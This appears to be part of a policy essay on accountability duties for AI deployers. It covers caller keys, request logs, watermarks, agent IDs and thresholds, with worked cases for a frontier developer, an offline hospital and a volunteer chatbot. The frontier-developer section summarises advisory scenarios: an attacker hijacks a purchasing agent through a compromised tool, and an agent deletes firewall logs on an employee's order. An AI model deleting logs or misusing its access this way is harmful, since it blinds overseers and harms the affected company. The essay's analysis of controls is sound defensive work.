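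These organisations have an interest in lighter rules, but their objection is reasonable. A volunteer may be able to add a logging switch in an afternoon, but could not check thousands of passports or answer court orders from several countries. A law could avoid most of that burden by covering only software that companies sell and requiring only local functions from it.

Some maintainers defend default-on reporting. TRL, Hugging Face's library for training models, sends usage reports unless the user opts out or runs it in offline mode. The *TRL documentation* argues that without these reports, maintainers can't tell which features people use or which hardware to test.

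In February 2023, Russ Cox, who led work on Google's programming language Go, made a similar proposal to collect usage data by default. After many programmers objected, he changed the plan to require consent. Since 2024, Go's tools have kept usage counts on the programmer's own machine by default and uploaded them only if the programmer agrees. Model-serving software could handle request logs the same way.

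### A different answer for each function

Requiring callers to present a key reveals almost no information and mainly protects the deployer. Jupyter Notebook, a program for running code in a browser, has required one by default since late 2016. It generates a random token when it starts and puts the token in a web address that the user opens. vLLM or Ollama could do the same without collecting anyone's name. Some existing client programs would need updating, and deployers who want an open server could turn the requirement off.

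A local log without prompts is more sensitive, but it may be the only record an investigator can get. Logging full prompts is riskier, and central reporting of prompts would concentrate the risks of theft, surveillance and misuse.

| Function | What leaves the deployer's machine | Setting with the best support |
|---|---|---|
| Random key for callers | Nothing | Default-on |
| Request log without prompts | Nothing, unless the deployer or a court releases it | Default-on, with automatic deletion |
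| Request log with prompts | Nothing by default, but a thief could read conversations | Optional, except for high-risk agents |
| Verified deployer name | The name, and perhaps which services the agent contacts | Optional, though some services may require it |
| Watermark that says only "AI-generated" | A sign that a model wrote the text | Default-on where a law requires it, otherwise optional |
| Watermark with a deployer number | A link from each long text to its deployer | Optional |
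| Central reporting of prompts | Conversations, including private ones | Optional |

Output attribution is the hardest of the three functions to justify as a general default. A deployer number in an essay helps only if somebody later investigates that essay, but a default would affect every other text too. By contrast, a website that receives an agent's request can immediately use the name on it to decide how to respond.

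### Limited experiments with IDs

Chan and colleagues recommend trying IDs where AI systems can do the most damage, such as in large financial transactions and when contacting people. A service could still admit agents without IDs but limit how often they send requests. If a government wanted a mandate, it could require banks to ask for IDs when AI systems make large transfers, which wouldn't require anyone to change vLLM.

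This plan lets someone run an unidentified model at home without losing access to everything else. But a limit on unidentified agents works only if the service can tell them apart. If a phone service allowed each agent 20 calls a day, a scammer who wanted 10,000 calls could claim to have 500 agents. The service would have to apply the limit to something harder to multiply, such as a paid account.

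An agent can also pretend to be human. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring IDs from visitors who fail a test for bots, but note that software is getting better at passing such tests. People could also lend an ID to someone else.

Even optional IDs could become hard to avoid. If most agents favor identified agents, unidentified ones will be at a serious disadvantage, and their users may have to adopt IDs despite the privacy risks. An experiment should therefore measure how much slower or less successful unidentified agents are, as well as how much abuse the IDs prevent.

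### Duties that depend on capability, scale or use

Governments already use several kinds of threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

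6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ calculations

This is about one-fourteenth of the EU threshold. A threshold based on training would miss models of the size most common on exposed Ollama servers, even though such models can write phishing messages well. Capability thresholds make more sense for rare but severe risks, such as advanced cyberattacks, which small models are less able to carry out.

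Scale is easier to check for a public service. California's threshold of a million monthly users exempts small projects, but a fraudster can do a lot of harm with one server and no customers. Maintainers also can't build a monthly user count into ordinary serving software, because one product may run on many servers.

SentinelLABS would vary the approach by location, with ordinary controls for servers in the cloud and separate clean-up measures for servers on home connections.

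| Basis for the duty | Example | A private 8-billion-parameter model at home | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | EU threshold for systemic risk | Not covered | Small models can still write scams |
| Scale | California's million monthly users | Not covered | One harmful user may need no audience |
| Use | IDs for large payments or phone calls | Covered only when it does these things | The service must recognise an AI agent |
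| Location | Different measures for cloud and home servers | Covered by home clean-up measures | Deployers can move |

How a model is used is the best general basis for requiring identification, because use is closest to the harm. A rule based on use can also place the duty on a bank or telephone company, which regulators already supervise and whose systems the deployer can't edit. Capability is a better basis for rules about a frontier developer's own agents, since those agents may be dangerous before the company has released anything to the public.

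### A frontier developer's internal agents

A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models, may run thousands of agents on its own machines. It knows it is the deployer, but it also needs to know which agent did what, and on whose instructions.

In May 2026, six government agencies from five countries, including Australia's cybersecurity centre (ASD's ACSC), published joint advice on these problems, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In one of its scenarios, a purchasing agent has broad access to a company's finances. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because a trusted agent made every change.

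In another scenario, an employee asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because it has permission to delete the logs and doesn't check whether the employee may order this. An agent's ID alone wouldn't prevent either problem. The log also has to show who gave each instruction, and the agent must not be able to delete the log.

The agencies recommend giving each agent a separate identity and authenticating it continuously, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. They also want companies to monitor prompts, tool calls and internal reasoning, and to require a person's approval before logs are deleted, according to TechInformed. In July, ASD (2026), the ACSC's parent agency, also advised companies to have a way to stop an agent during a task.

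All of this is voluntary, but there is a strong case for making agent IDs and protected logs mandatory at frontier developers. These developers are few, they can afford the work, and most of the records concern their own machines. Their agents can also harm outsiders, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

The developer might object that detailed logs would contain valuable research secrets. To protect these, it could keep the logs on its own machines and send outsiders only hashes. Since the developer controls the software, it could evade logging by leaving out the code, but a large company has employees who may report this and a lot to lose if a regulator finds out. The law should apply to the developer whatever serving software it uses.

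### A hospital running a model offline

A hospital might use Llama in vLLM to summarise patients' records on a server with no internet connection. Staff would learn nothing new from a verified hospital name, and no outside service would receive the model's requests. If the software had to confirm the hospital's identity with a central service every day, the model could stop working the day after installation.

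A hospital that serves a model with vLLM needs to know which member of staff asked about which patient. US health privacy rules already require systems that hold electronic patient data to record and examine activity. The best place to log this is the application that staff sign in to, because vLLM may receive only one shared API key. vLLM's log could add the model version and the time, with a request ID to link the two records.

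Logging full prompts would duplicate the most sensitive parts of the patient record. The hospital may need to keep some prompts to investigate a bad summary, but it should make that choice itself and encrypt the text. Many hospitals would probably refuse to report prompts centrally.

A watermark would add little inside the hospital's records system, which can label each summary as AI-generated and keep the label with it. For this hospital, a default key and a local log that omits prompts would be useful, and everything else should be optional. Default-on functions must work offline or fail without stopping the model.

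### A volunteer project with a small open model

Suppose five volunteers rent a GPU and offer a free chatbot based on an 8-billion-parameter model. It only writes text and answers about 2,000 requests a day. At 500 bytes per request, a log without prompts would take up only 30 MB after 30 days.

The volunteers would spend more time answering requests to delete data and deciding who may read the log. Automatic deletion after 30 days would reduce both tasks. They could group model requests by temporary pseudonym and set a daily limit for each. This would deter resellers without requiring the volunteers to collect passports.

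Outsiders should be able to contact the project, but they don't need the volunteers' home addresses. A working e-mail address on the website would be enough for most complaints. In a serious case, the police could ask the host for the name of whoever pays for the GPU. Requiring a volunteer to put their legal name in every output would expose them to harassment and add little information beyond what the host already has on record.

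A volunteer-run project that serves people in the EU under its own name probably has to mark outputs as AI-generated, but probably doesn't have to include a volunteer's name. An add-on that needs little setup would help such a project more than it would help a company with its own engineers, so maintainers of serving software have a good reason to make marking easy even if they leave it off by default.

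The project's duties should grow if the volunteers let the chatbot make phone calls. The model would be just as small and have the same few users, but it could now bother or deceive people who never chose to use it. The telephone company could require an ID for those calls and let the text-only chatbot continue without one.
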